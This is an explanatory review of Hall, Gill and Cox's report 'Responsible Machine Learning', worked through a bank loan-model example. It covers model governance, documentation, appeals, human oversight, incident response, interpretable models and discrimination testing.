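# "Responsible Machine Learning" (2020) by Patrick Hall, Navdeep Gill and Benjamin Cox

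## What the report is and how it defines responsible machine learning

*Responsible Machine Learning*, by Patrick Hall, Navdeep Gill and Benjamin Cox, is a 67-page guide to reducing harm from machine learning (ML), which is software that derives its rules for prediction or decision from data. O'Reilly Media published it in October 2020 with the subtitle *Actionable Strategies for Mitigating Risks and Driving Adoption*, and rates it "intermediate to advanced". The authors address both the managers who decide whether to use ML and the practitioners who build it, because they think some people in each group use ML without soberly weighing its dangers. They hope careful practice will become so common that it no longer needs a separate name.

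Hall, Gill and Cox all had ties to H2O.ai, a company that sold ML software and distributed *Responsible Machine Learning* from its website. When they presented the report in a company webinar, *Actionable Strategies for Mitigating Risk & Driving Adoption with Responsible ML*, Cox was H2O.ai's director of product marketing, Gill was a lead data scientist there and Hall was an advisory consultant. Hall had earlier led the company's work on responsible AI, which produced one of the first commercial applications for explaining models and reducing bias in them, according to his O'Reilly biography. He had since become principal scientist at bnh.ai, a law firm that specializes in AI, according to his byline on an article with Burt.

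H2O.ai had a commercial interest in the report's advice. Hall, Gill and Cox recommend models that people can understand, and the company promoted its product Driverless AI on that ground. In *Building an AI Aware Organization*, it described the tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability on such platforms as "minimal to almost none". Readers therefore have reason to check the report's claims about software against independent tests, and to ask whether Hall, Gill and Cox pass too quickly over the option of using no model at all. Hall's law firm also had an interest, since worry about AI failures and lawsuits brings clients to such a firm. These interests don't make the advice wrong, and much of it, such as having people review models and retiring old ones, requires no H2O.ai product. The technical workflow comes from *A responsible machine learning workflow with focus on interpretable models*,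 a peer-reviewed paper for which Gill, Hall and colleagues used common Python programming tools.

### Why an accurate model can still do harm

Suppose a bank wants software to estimate how likely each loan applicant is to default. It collects records of past borrowers' income, debts and payment history, and whether they repaid. A training algorithm starts with a rough formula that uses these financial details to predict the chance of default. It compares the predictions with what the borrowers did, adjusts the numbers in the formula to reduce the errors, and repeats this many times. The finished formula is the model, which the bank tests on records it kept out of the training. If the model is accurate enough, engineers deploy it, meaning they connect it to the live application system. It then scores new applicants, and the bank turns down those whose predicted chance of default is above some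 cutoff.

A good test result shows only that the model predicts well on average, for people like the bank's past borrowers, under past conditions. Conditions change, and in *What to Do When AI Fails* (2020), an O'Reilly article, Hall and the lawyer Andrew Burt expected models to falter during the COVID-19 pandemic because no historical data resembled it. A high average can also hide failures in rare cases. Hall and Burt mention a tumor-detection model that could perform well overall while consistently missing a rare and aggressive cancer, and a loan model can fail a small group of applicants in the same way. A model may also be right for a bad reason, like a well-known image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. And the bank has no repayment records for the people it refused, so its test cannot show how well the model would judge them. Hall later stated the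 goal as models that "perform as expected once deployed", in *Contemporary Machine Learning Risk Management*, the first chapter of *Machine Learning for High-Risk Applications* (2023), by Hall, Curtis and Pandey.

### Failures, attacks and the incident count

In the opening chapter, *Introduction to Responsible Machine Learning*, the authors list five common ways for ML to fail. In the bank's case they would look like this:

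- **Opaque mechanisms:** nobody at the bank can tell a refused applicant what counted against her.
- **Discrimination:** the model treats one social group worse than another.
- **Security holes:** an intruder can copy the model or tamper with it.
- **Privacy harms:** borrowers' financial records leak or go to uses they never agreed to.
- **Decay:** the predictions get worse as the economy moves away from the conditions in the training data.

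The authors treat deliberate attacks separately. Insiders can alter the training data or the model. Outsiders can manipulate the model's predictions or steal its design. Someone can also hide malicious code in data or models that the bank gets from a third party. A failure or attack becomes an "AI incident" when it gets out of control and significantly harms the operator or the public.

Hall, Gill and Cox compare ML with jetliners and nuclear reactors, which can also fail by themselves or come under attack. They complain that people who work in ML, unlike people in some of those older industries, don't seem to regard reducing risk as a primary duty. Aviation is a good model for sharing records of past accidents, which McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, credits with much of the industry's safety. He cites an 81-fold fall in deaths per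 passenger mile since 1970, but also points out that aircraft accidents happen in one well-defined setting, whereas people can use AI in any setting. ML errors can also be harder to notice than plane crashes. This matters a lot in the loan example, because an applicant who is wrongly refused may never learn that the model made a mistake, and Hall and Burt say that some wrong results are an expected feature of ML.

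Hall, Gill and Cox cite over 1,000 reports of AI incidents as evidence that the danger is real. McGregor's paper introduced the AI Incident Database, a public archive that also held more than 1,000 reports in late 2020. He explains that these reports are documents such as news articles, and that several often cover one incident. The crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 alone accounted for 18 reports. Hall was among the people who had collected many of the incidents, and he now has a vote on the database's board, according to its *About* page.

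The closest current match to the 2020 figure is the number of reports in the same database. McGregor (2026), in *Funding the AIID*, put it at over 5,000 in January 2026. In June, a search described in eDiscovery Today's *The AI Incident Database* (2026) returned 6,330 reports, of which 403 concerned "issues", meaning hazards that had not yet led to a harmful event. That leaves about 5,900 incident reports, nearly six times the 2020 figure. There are far fewer separate incidents. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, gives 1618 as the latest incident number at the end of July. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, has a much larger count. Its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* showed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026, but it gathers these automatically from news coverage, and its hazards include mere warnings, such as Elon Musk's remarks that AI could cause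 human extinction.

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these counts. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, stress that the entries record public allegations, and that comparing safety would require knowing how much each system is used. They expect wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language news to be overrepresented. The editors' choices also affect the counts. For example, the database has a cluster of cases from Kosovo in 2026 partly because Atherton looked for them. The sixfold rise probably comes from a combination of more harm, wider use of AI and more diligent collecting. This hardly matters for *Responsible Machine Learning*, which only needed to show in 2020 that failures happen.

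A bigger problem for the 2020 list is that it covers ML that fails or is attacked, but not working ML that people use to harm others. Atherton sorted 64 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 under scams, influence operations and synthetic sexual imagery, and most of those 64 involved this kind of misuse.

### Two diagrams in place of a definition

Hall, Gill and Cox collect other people's definitions of responsible ML instead of giving a single definition. They say the idea needs time to develop, with contributions from many kinds of practitioners, researchers and decision makers. The computer scientist Virginia Dignum stresses human responsibility for developing AI according to human values. The Institute for Ethical AI & Machine Learning has eight principles, including reproducible results and a plan for workers whose jobs AI replaces. Hall, Gill and Cox draw a common core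 from these and similar guidelines: systems should be transparent, let people appeal decisions, work reliably over time, discriminate as little as possible and come from designers of varied backgrounds.

This modesty was reasonable in 2020, but without written criteria, almost any company could call its ML responsible. The report partly makes up for this with two diagrams, which it calls visual definitions. One is a Venn diagram by Cox and H2O.ai that presents responsible AI as a combination of six existing fields. The last column below applies each field to the bank.

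| Part | What the authors mean by it | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical AI | Fairness in predictions across categories of people | Comparing approval rates between racial groups |
| Explainable AI | The ability to explain a model after developers have built it | Listing the factors that lowered one applicant's score |
| Interpretable ML | Transparent designs that people can follow | Using a model in which higher income can never raise the predicted risk |
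| Human-centered ML | Meaningful interaction between people and ML systems | Giving applicants a clear way to contest a refusal |
| Secure AI | Debugging, and protection against insiders and cyberattacks | Limiting who can change the training records |
| Compliance | Alignment with laws and official guidance | Checking refusals against fair-lending law |

Responsible AI is the combination of all six parts, so strength in one does not excuse weakness in another. For example, a bank could clearly explain a model that discriminates. The parts do not fully match the report's list of failures. Privacy has no part of its own and enters mainly through compliance with data protection law, and none of the six clearly covers decay. The "Ethical AI" part is also narrower than its name suggests. It covers statistical measures of fairness, while *Responsible AI*, a textbook chapter, also covers historical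 discrimination and structural bias, which equal approval rates alone may not remedy.

The workflow diagram fills some of these gaps. The authors adapted it from the paper by Gill and colleagues, who tested two kinds of constrained model on simulated and mortgage data, and they intend it for people who build ML systems day to day. In an ordinary project, the bank's team would prepare data, train several candidate models, pick the most accurate and deploy it. The diagram keeps the usual steps but emphasizes transparency and human review. It also calls for several performance measures, including fairness, privacy and security, so the team could choose a slightly less accurate model because it discriminates less or reveals less about borrowers. Finally, the diagram covers the end of a model's life. The bank has to decide when a decaying model should stop scoring people, which a team concerned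 only with launching it can easily forget.

Neither diagram shows how to trade one measure against another, such as how much accuracy the bank should give up for a smaller gap in approval rates. Hall, Gill and Cox rely on the law for these decisions, which is why both diagrams include compliance. In their experience, law and regulation offer some of the clearest guidance on hard ethical questions in ML, and legality is often the deciding concern in high-stakes uses. They name the European Union's data protection law (GDPR), the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bars discrimination in lending, and the Federal Reserve's SR 11-7 guidance on governing models at banks. The argument is strongest for lenders, who have had detailed rules for decades. It is weaker in fields with little legislation, where a company that aims only to comply could still legally do a good deal of harm.

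### People, processes and technology

The three middle chapters cover people, processes and technology. The first deals with an organization's culture and the humans who oversee its ML, the second with changes to how the organization governs its models, and the third with tools that help people understand and trust those models. Datanami's *Actionable Strategies for Mitigating Risks & Driving Adoption with Responsible Machine Learning* (2020), a promotional article for the report, traces this division to a search for statistical methods of explaining models, which grew to include questions about people and processes.

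People, processes and technology depend on one another. For example, an applicant rejected by a bank may complain that its model used an outdated debt. She gets no remedy unless the technology can show that the debt lowered her score, a process carries her complaint to someone within a reasonable time, and that person has the authority to overrule the model.

### Does understanding risk increase trust?

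In the closing chapter, *Driving Value with Responsible Machine Learning Innovation*, the authors present the business case. Organizations that adopt AI often ask how they can trust a model and how risky it is. Hall, Gill and Cox see a "flywheel effect" between the answers, in which progress on one helps with the other. The more you understand a system's risks, the more you can trust it.

Understanding a model cannot always justify more trust in it, because it can also reveal that the model deserves less. Suppose a bank has 100 loan models, 80 of them sound, and a review clears 80% of the sound ones and flags 90% of the unsound ones. It clears 66 models, 64 of them sound, and flags 34, 16 of them sound. Before the review, the bank should have been 80% confident in any given model. Afterwards, it should be about 97% confident in a model that passed and 47% confident in one that did not. Its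 average confidence across all 100 models is still 80%. The review helps the bank decide which models to trust, but the bank has grounds for more trust overall only when someone repairs the flagged models or takes them out of use.

The authors' claim holds in a more limited form, since an organization that understands the risks can fix some of them and then have good reason to trust the improved system. But "Driving Adoption" is in the subtitle, and a hurried reader could take the flywheel to mean that studying a model is a step toward deploying it. The chapter opens with a VentureBeat headline about why 87% of data science projects never reach production. A bank that rightly dropped its loan model after a bad review would add to that figure.

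People can also think they understand a model when they do not. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Lipton warned that developers who tune explanations to satisfy their audience may, deliberately or not, produce plausible but misleading ones. He compared this to admissions officials crediting their decisions to "leadership" or "originality" when those decisions often disguise racial or gender discrimination. A bank's managers could trust a loan model because of such an explanation and be worse off than if they had none. Hall, Gill and Cox seem aware of the danger, since they open this same chapter with AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that the greatest danger of AI is people concluding too early that they understand it.

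## Setting up governance, documentation and human oversight

A bank can guard against misplaced confidence in its models by assigning someone to question them. Hall, Gill and Cox discuss this kind of oversight in their chapters on people and processes. There is more practical detail in SR 11-7, the bank guidance they cite in their opening chapter, and in *What to Do When AI Fails*, by Hall and Burt.

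### Deciding who is responsible

An organization should first decide who answers for each model and who may challenge it. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, described one arrangement in *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the letter that introduced SR 11-7. They asked boards of directors to keep the risk from models within limits the boards would accept. Senior managers had to act on known weaknesses, for instance by restricting what staff could use a model for. Internal auditors judged whether the whole arrangement worked.

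The main safeguard was validation, which means checking that a model performs as intended. The regulators generally wanted validators who neither built nor used the model and had no stake in whether it passed. Developers could run some of the checks if an independent person reviewed the results. For the loan model, a validator would ask whether the bank had good reasons for its choice of data and method. She would watch for changes in the economy or in the kind of people applying. She would also compare predictions with outcomes, for example by checking whether about 5% of borrowers with a predicted 5% chance of default did default. The regulators asked banks to review every model at least once a year, including models bought from vendors.

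They called the principle "effective challenge", meaning critical review by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. It depends on incentives, competence and influence. An analyst whose bonus depends on launching the loan model has little incentive to find fault with it. A lawyer who cannot follow the statistics may lack the competence to review it. A skilled validator has no influence if the head of lending can ignore her memo.

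The regulators' full guidance, which the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted in 2017 as its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), explains why the people who use a model make poor critics of it. Users concentrate on whatever affects their own results or pay, and seldom question an error that benefits them. At the bank, lending managers will notice if a model approves too many people who default, because the losses appear in their accounts. They will probably not notice the good borrowers it turned away. So the bank also needs criticism from outside the lending department.

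### What replaced SR 11-7

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve announced in *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models, according to its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026).

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the principle of effective challenge. Challengers still need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about changes. The regulators also advise banks to identify the individuals responsible for each stage of a model's life. But they have relaxed much of the other guidance. They have dropped the yearly review, and banks may set the timing of reviews according to a model's purpose and practical constraints. The regulators now consider the rigor of a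 validation more important than the validators' place in the organization. Banks can use a model before validating it when the need is urgent, if they compensate with measures such as closer monitoring.

The new guidance also applies to fewer banks. The FDIC's earlier version mostly exempted banks with under $1 billion in assets. The regulators now expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion, and according to the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), it generally does not apply to smaller banks unless they have significant exposure to model risk. Supervisors will not criticize even a large bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. This weakens Hall, Gill and Cox's argument that regulation offers some of the clearest guidance. The procedures in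 SR 11-7 remain sensible, but a manager can no longer justify their cost by pointing to the regulator.

Neither version mainly protects loan applicants. In 2026 the regulators defined model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, and the examples in the 2011 text were harms to the bank, including to its reputation. A bank that wrongly refuses a creditworthy person loses only a little interest. Fair-lending law covers part of this gap. An organization that borrows these procedures should also count the harm its errors do to other people, as Hall and Burt do when they include threats to health, safety and third parties.

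The 2026 guidance covers conventional ML, such as the loan model, but not generative AI, which produces content such as text, or agentic AI, which takes actions by itself. In November the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners assess these newer systems, named after the US government's current term for AI. It suggests classifying systems by their possible consequences and how much control people give them, because a simple program that can move money may be riskier than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework creates no supervisory expectations for banks. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, got their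 own examination questions in September.

### Keeping records

The second step is to keep records detailed enough to explain a mistake months later. The fourth chapter, *Technology*, lists what a team should track: datasets, preprocessing steps (how data is cleaned and converted before the model uses it), the model, validation results, human sign-offs and deployment details.

Suppose a woman paid off a debt in January, but in April the bank refuses her a loan because its software counted the debt as unpaid. The company that supplies the bank's credit records had changed its date format on March 3. The bank's software could not read the new settlement dates and treated those debts as still open. The records would let a team work backwards from her refusal:

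| Record | What the team learns |
|---|---|
| Deployment details | Version 4 of the model has scored every applicant since November |
| Model | Version 4 gives heavy weight to unpaid debts |
| Datasets | All the training records used the old date format |
| Preprocessing steps | The code marks a debt as unpaid when it cannot read the settlement date |
| Validation results | Nobody tested the system with unreadable dates |
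| Human sign-offs | The names of the validator who accepted the tests and the manager who approved the launch |

The team now knows how the error happened, but not who else it harmed. The list covers only the model's history, so the bank also needs a log of each decision, with the data it received about the applicant, the model version, the score and the outcome. The team can then search the log for everyone with a settled debt whom the model scored after March 3. The log contains a lot of sensitive financial information, so the bank must restrict access to it and delete old entries.

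Hall, Gill and Cox also recommend recording the versions of code and third-party software, since a different version can change a model's output. Without this record, the team might rerun the woman's application and get a different score only because a version had changed. Hall and Burt would add a description of the system's normal behavior and an estimate of what shutting it down would cost the business, which are both hard to work out during an emergency.

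In 2011 the regulators usefully specified that records should be detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it operates, its limitations and its key assumptions. In 2026 they wrote only that "adequate" documentation helps, for example by keeping track of recommendations and the responses to them.

Little direct evidence shows that documentation improves governance. Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI*, examined the descriptions that developers attach to models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and often left out limitations and evaluation results, which a reviewer would especially want. The researchers also wrote detailed descriptions for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and found that the new descriptions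 were moderately associated with more weekly downloads. That suggests people value documentation, but downloads don't show whether anyone used a model more safely. The better argument for keeping records is that without them, the bank in this example could not find the other people it had wrongly refused.

### Letting people appeal and staff override

In an appeal, the person affected asks the organization to reconsider. An override is a staff member's decision to set aside the model's output. Hall, Gill and Cox consider interpretability crucial for both. They point to methods that measure how much each piece of information contributed to a prediction, which US lenders can use when preparing the notices they send to rejected applicants.

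In the example, the model estimates the woman's chance of default at 14%, and the bank refuses anyone above 10%. Her notice gives an unpaid debt as the main reason, along with the name of an office that handles appeals. She sends that office a letter from her former creditor confirming that she paid in January. A reviewer who had no part in the refusal finds her entry in the decision log, compares it with the letter and sees that the bank's software had recorded the debt incorrectly. He corrects the record and runs the same version of the model again. The estimate falls to 6%, so the bank offers her the loan and tells her what went wrong. The reviewer also reports the faulty date to the team responsible for the model, since other applicants may have the same problem.

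This appeal was easy because the model produced an acceptable result once it had the right data. Sometimes the data are correct but leave out something important, such as a debt an applicant ran up during a medical emergency that is now over. Rerunning the model would not help, so someone needs the authority to approve the loan anyway. The bank should record the reason for each override and have a second person review a sample. Otherwise, staff could use overrides to favor friends or bring back the discrimination that the bank tried to remove from the model.

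Appeals help only the people who complain. A bank that corrects only the errors they report could leave most of the people it harmed without a remedy.

### Why human reviewers miss errors

A person who makes the final decision may still miss a model's mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

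The problem extends beyond radiology. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI performed worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. Combinations tended to produce gains when the people alone were better than the AI. For the bank, this suggests sending reviewers the cases where they have information the model lacks, such as the creditor's letter. Asking them to approve every score is likely to achieve much less.

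When reviewers see a model's advice also matters. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to change meals to contain fewer carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI. Some participants had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These measures reduced reliance on bad advice more than adding explanations did. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a bank that chose its review software by staff satisfaction might pick a less effective design.

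None of this work tested loan officers handling real appeals, so the effects could be much larger or smaller at a bank. I still expect reviewers to do better if they read the applicant's evidence before they see the score, have enough time and can change the decision without a manager's permission. The bank can check by slipping a few applications with known errors into their work and counting how many they catch.

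### Looking for weaknesses before they cause harm

The fourth step is to prepare for failure, starting with a search for weaknesses through security audits, red teaming and bug bounties. Hall, Gill and Cox include these methods in their chapter on processes and expect technical defenses to work better in combination with them.

In a security audit, specialists check a system methodically for known weaknesses. At the bank, they might find that a former employee can still alter the training data. A red team imitates an attacker with a particular goal, such as getting a loan for an invented person or copying the model by sending it thousands of applications. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. The bank could not safely let strangers experiment on its live system, so it would need to give them a separate copy without real borrowers' data.

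Bounties can also uncover discrimination. In 2021 Twitter offered prizes for finding harms in the software it had used to crop images. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, showed that the software tended to favor faces after he edited them to look slimmer, younger or lighter-skinned. His $3,500 prize was cheap for such a finding, but a company also has to pay staff to read the submissions and fix the problems they reveal.

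### Responding to an incident in six phases

Some failures will get past these checks. Hall and Burt therefore advise organizations to decide in advance who responds to an incident, what they do and how they keep managers informed. As a starting point they suggested the *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* from NIST, the US standards agency, which NIST replaced with a new edition in April 2025. Security teams commonly divide the work into six phases, and the bank could apply them to its date error as follows:

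1. **Preparation.** Before anything goes wrong, the bank names a response leader, a technical lead, a lawyer and someone to deal with customers. It gives the leader the power to suspend the model at any hour, and the team rehearses with an invented failure.
2. **Identification.** The appeals reviewer reports the woman's case on April 20. The team searches the decision log and finds 420 applicants whose settled debts the software had counted as unpaid. It judges the incident serious because the error is still occurring and is costing people loans.
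3. **Containment.** The team stops automatic refusals for anyone with a past debt and sends those applications to loan officers. Going back to version 3 of the model would not help, because it receives its data through the same faulty code. The team also copies the logs before anyone changes the system.
4. **Eradication.** Engineers correct the code and make it reject any file with unreadable dates. They look for other models that use the same supplier's data, and an independent validator tests the repair.
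5. **Recovery.** The bank restores automatic decisions gradually and watches the refusal rate. It rescores the 420 applicants and finds that it should have approved 90 of them. Only four of the 90 had complained, so the bank writes to the other 86 and offers to reconsider.
6. **Lessons learned.** The team works out why nobody noticed for seven weeks. It adds an alarm for sudden changes in the share of applicants with unpaid debts, requires the supplier to announce format changes, and updates the records and the plan.

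Hall and Burt want lawyers involved from the start of an AI project, partly because some incidents trigger legal duties to notify regulators or consumers. Lawyers can also use legal privilege to keep some internal discussions confidential, which protects the bank in a lawsuit but could keep other lenders from learning from its incidents. Hall and Burt encourage organizations to report incidents publicly where feasible, but admit that the risk of liability makes this difficult.

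A small lender cannot afford all of this. For *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, Hopkins and Booth (2021) interviewed 17 people from organizations such as startups and public bodies. They found that tight resources and the lack of in-house researchers made responsible development harder, but their interviews do not show which safeguards give the most protection for the money. In the earlier guidance, the FDIC accepted that a simple bank using a vendor's models might manage without its own technical developers, but it still had to make sure the models suited its business. A small lender could reasonably put off a bug bounty and begin with one person responsible for the model, an occasional outside review, a log of decisions, and an appeals contact who can correct mistakes. It should also write down how to switch the model off and who will handle applications while it is off.

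## Building, testing and repairing a model

Appeals staff and validators can correct only the faults that someone has found. Hall, Gill and Cox explain in their fourth chapter, *Technology*, how to build a model that people can inspect, how to test it and how to repair the faults found in testing.

### Making results repeatable

The software that trains a model may start from random numbers or pick random samples of borrowers, so two runs on the same records can produce different models. Many of these may be about equally accurate, which Hall, Gill and Cox call the "multiplicity of good models". The bank's developers therefore can't tell whether a change to their code improved the loan model unless they hold everything else constant.

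Developers choose a starting number, called the seed, that determines which random numbers the software draws, so reusing the seed gives the same draws. To reproduce a model, they also need the same data, the same versions of all the software and similar hardware. They can save the software environment in a container, a package that runs the same way on another machine.

A fixed seed makes a result repeatable, but it can also hide how arbitrary the result is. Suppose the bank trains the loan model with 20 different seeds, and 12 of the models approve a certain applicant while eight refuse her. If the bank had used only one seed and the model had refused her, it would not have learned that the refusal depended on the seed. Hall, Gill and Cox recommend using seeds consistently. The bank should also test different seeds and refer applicants whose outcomes change to a person.

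### Does an interpretable model cost accuracy?

The bank can choose an interpretable loan model or rely on a post hoc explanation, which summarizes a model's behavior after training. Many developers have accepted opaque models because they assumed interpretable ones were less accurate. Hall, Gill and Cox call this an informal belief that recent studies have put in doubt. They suggest trying an interpretable model first, especially for tabular data (data in rows and columns), such as the bank's loan records.

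One of their suggestions is the explainable boosting machine (EBM). It learns a separate curve for each input, plus a few for pairs of inputs, and adds up the results:

score = baseline + f(income) + g(debt) + h(income, debt)

A reviewer can plot each curve to see how the score changes with income. "Responsible Machine Learning" also suggests constrained boosted trees. Boosted trees are a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Developers constrain them by forbidding any branch that would make a higher income raise the predicted risk.

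Gill and colleagues compared ordinary models with constrained versions of them. They used boosted trees and neural networks, including an "explainable" network that adds up several small networks whose curves people can plot. The data were 100,000 cases simulated from a known formula and 200,000 US mortgages from 2018. For the mortgages, the models used ten inputs to predict which loans cost at least 1.5 percentage points more per year than similar loans. The table gives each model's AUC on cases outside the training data. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case, such as a high-priced loan, above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

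| Model | Simulated data | Mortgages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boosted trees | 0.847 | 0.828 |
| Constrained boosted trees | 0.842 | 0.814 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.850 | 0.871 |
| Explainable neural network | 0.851 | 0.868 |

The constraints reduced performance only slightly by this measure. However, the constrained trees classified 76.5% of the test mortgages correctly, compared with 79.5% for the ordinary trees. They made about 1,200 more mistakes among 39,662 loans, although they found more of the high-priced ones. Three of the four researchers worked at H2O.ai. The task also had only ten inputs, which may have limited the advantage of a complex model.

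Recent work supports a modest version of the claim. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes additive models, the family that includes EBMs, as competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets. But it also notes that boosted trees generally beat neural networks on such data, which makes them a harder benchmark to match. *XNNTab* (2025) reports that its interpretable network matched a popular boosted-tree program on two datasets and fell slightly short on another.

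The choice of interpretable model matters too. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. EBMs were among the best at predicting quantities, but the ranking was less predictable for classification, such as separating borrowers who will default from those who won't. The bank should try several kinds of model on its own records and measure how much accuracy it gives up with each.

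### Three cautions about explanations

Shapley values are a common post hoc explanation. They divide a prediction among the inputs by averaging how much each input changes it over every possible order of adding them. Suppose the average applicant has an 8% predicted chance of default. For one woman, adding her income alone raises this to 9%, adding her debt alone raises it to 11%, and adding both raises it to 14%. Her debt contributes 3 points if it is added first and 5 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 4. The same method gives her income a value of 2. The values add up to the 6 points between her prediction and the average, and the bank can give her debt as the main reason for refusing her.

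Hall, Gill and Cox warn that explanations can lack fidelity, consistency or comprehensibility. Fidelity means that the explanation is accurate. If the notice gives the woman's debt as the main reason when her score depended mostly on her postcode, she'll appeal against the wrong thing. Consistency means that small changes to the training data or the model don't change the explanation much. If the bank retrains the model with a few extra records and her score stays the same, the main reason it gives her shouldn't switch from debt to income. Comprehensibility means that people understand the explanation, which they may not if it lists 40 contributions.

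*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) still warns that popular explanation methods may misrepresent a model's reasoning, although it relies on papers from 2018 and 2019 rather than new measurements. Hall's *Guidelines for Responsible and Human-Centered Use of Explainable Machine Learning* (2019) had already called explanations a "faulty safeguard" when people use them to defend harmful opaque models. Hall, Gill and Cox recommend pairing explanations with interpretable models, so that people can check the explanation against the model's structure.

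Interpretable models can be hard to understand. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) argues that EBMs often learn shapes too irregular for practitioners to check against what they know. A bank that chooses an EBM should therefore ask a loan officer to read the curves before it calls the model interpretable. Koike's alternative allows only one simple shape for each pair of inputs. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as standard additive models and came close to more complex ones.

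### Finding faults, and the asthma case

ML is software, so it needs ordinary software tests. A unit test checks one piece of code and could have shown that the bank's software treated unreadable settlement dates as unpaid debts. An integration test checks that parts such as the supplier's files and the model work together. A functional test checks the whole system from the user's point of view.

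A model can pass all of these tests and still have learned something false. Hall, Gill and Cox mention a well-known medical system that rated asthma patients as less likely than others to die of pneumonia. Asthma went along with greater medical attention, and the model mistook the benefit of this care for a benefit of asthma. Invented figures show how that can happen:

| | Asthma | No asthma |
|---|---|---|
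| Share who get intensive care | 90% | 20% |
| Deaths with intensive care | 5% | 2.5% |
| Deaths without intensive care | 20% | 10% |
| Deaths overall | 6.5% | 8.5% |

Asthma doubles the risk of death at either level of care, but asthma patients still die less often overall because most of them get intensive care. A model without data on care will therefore predict a lower risk for patients with asthma. If a hospital used that model to decide whom to send home, it could withhold the treatment that kept these patients alive.

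Sensitivity analysis means changing the inputs and seeing how the prediction changes. If an analyst adds asthma to a patient's record and the predicted risk of death falls from 8.5% to 6.5%, a doctor will see that something is wrong. Residual analysis, the study of a model's errors, can easily miss the problem because the model predicts that 6.5% of asthma patients will die, and 6.5% do. The error appears only when analysts separate patients by the care they got: among asthma patients without intensive care, the model still predicts 6.5%, but 20% die.

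The team could constrain the model so that asthma never lowers the predicted risk, or add an assertion, a rule that catches implausible outputs. Deleting the asthma column might not help, since an inhaler prescription carries much of the same information. These repairs also depend on someone noticing the fault, and other conditions that bring faster treatment could cause the same error. Hall, Gill and Cox call such fixes a "poor man's causality" and don't consider them a substitute for causal inference. Causal inference would mean estimating how each patient would fare without intensive care, which requires records of similar patients who received different care.

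### Comparing the model with a simpler one

A benchmark model is a simple, trusted model that developers compare with a complex one. A complex model that can't outperform it is not worth the extra effort. Developers can also study the cases that the benchmark got right and the complex model got wrong.

After launch, the bank can run both models on each application. Suppose the complex model estimates an applicant's chance of default at 0.72, the benchmark estimates it at 0.48, and the bank allows a gap of up to 0.15. The gap is 0.24, so the bank either uses the benchmark's estimate or sends the application to a person. It logs the disagreement either way, because a cluster of disagreements could be an early sign of an attack or faulty data.

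Hall, Gill and Cox say only that the threshold should be "reasonable". To choose one, the bank could run both models on 10,000 past applications. If a gap of 0.05 would send 1,500 of them to staff and a gap of 0.15 would send 300, the bank can compare those numbers with how many applications its staff have time to read carefully. It should also check how often the complex model was wrong in these cases.

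A review rule based only on the gap between the two models' estimates ignores the bank's cutoff for approving loans. This bank refuses anyone above 0.10, so it would refuse the applicant in the example whichever model it used. Someone with estimates of 0.06 and 0.14 would get a loan under one model but not the other, yet the gap of 0.08 would not trigger a review. The bank should therefore also refer for review every case in which the two models lead to different decisions.

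When the two models disagree, the benchmark will often be wrong, since the bank presumably chose the complex model for its greater accuracy. Falling back on the benchmark automatically would lose that accuracy in the cases where the models differ most. It makes sense when the complex model has clearly malfunctioned or a decision can't wait, but otherwise it is better for a person to decide. Both models can also be wrong at once. The faulty settlement dates could have raised both estimates by similar amounts, and no alarm would have gone off.

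### Testing for discrimination and repairing it

The adverse impact ratio is one group's rate of favorable outcomes divided by a reference group's rate. If the loan model approves 42% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, the ratio is 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, which comes from US employment guidelines of 1978, a ratio below 0.80 suggests discrimination. Gill and colleagues stress that this is a rule of thumb for enforcement agencies, not a law. They also ask whether the difference could be due to chance. With 50 applicants in each group, the difference in this example would narrowly miss the usual 5% standard of statistical significance. With 1,000 in each, it would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

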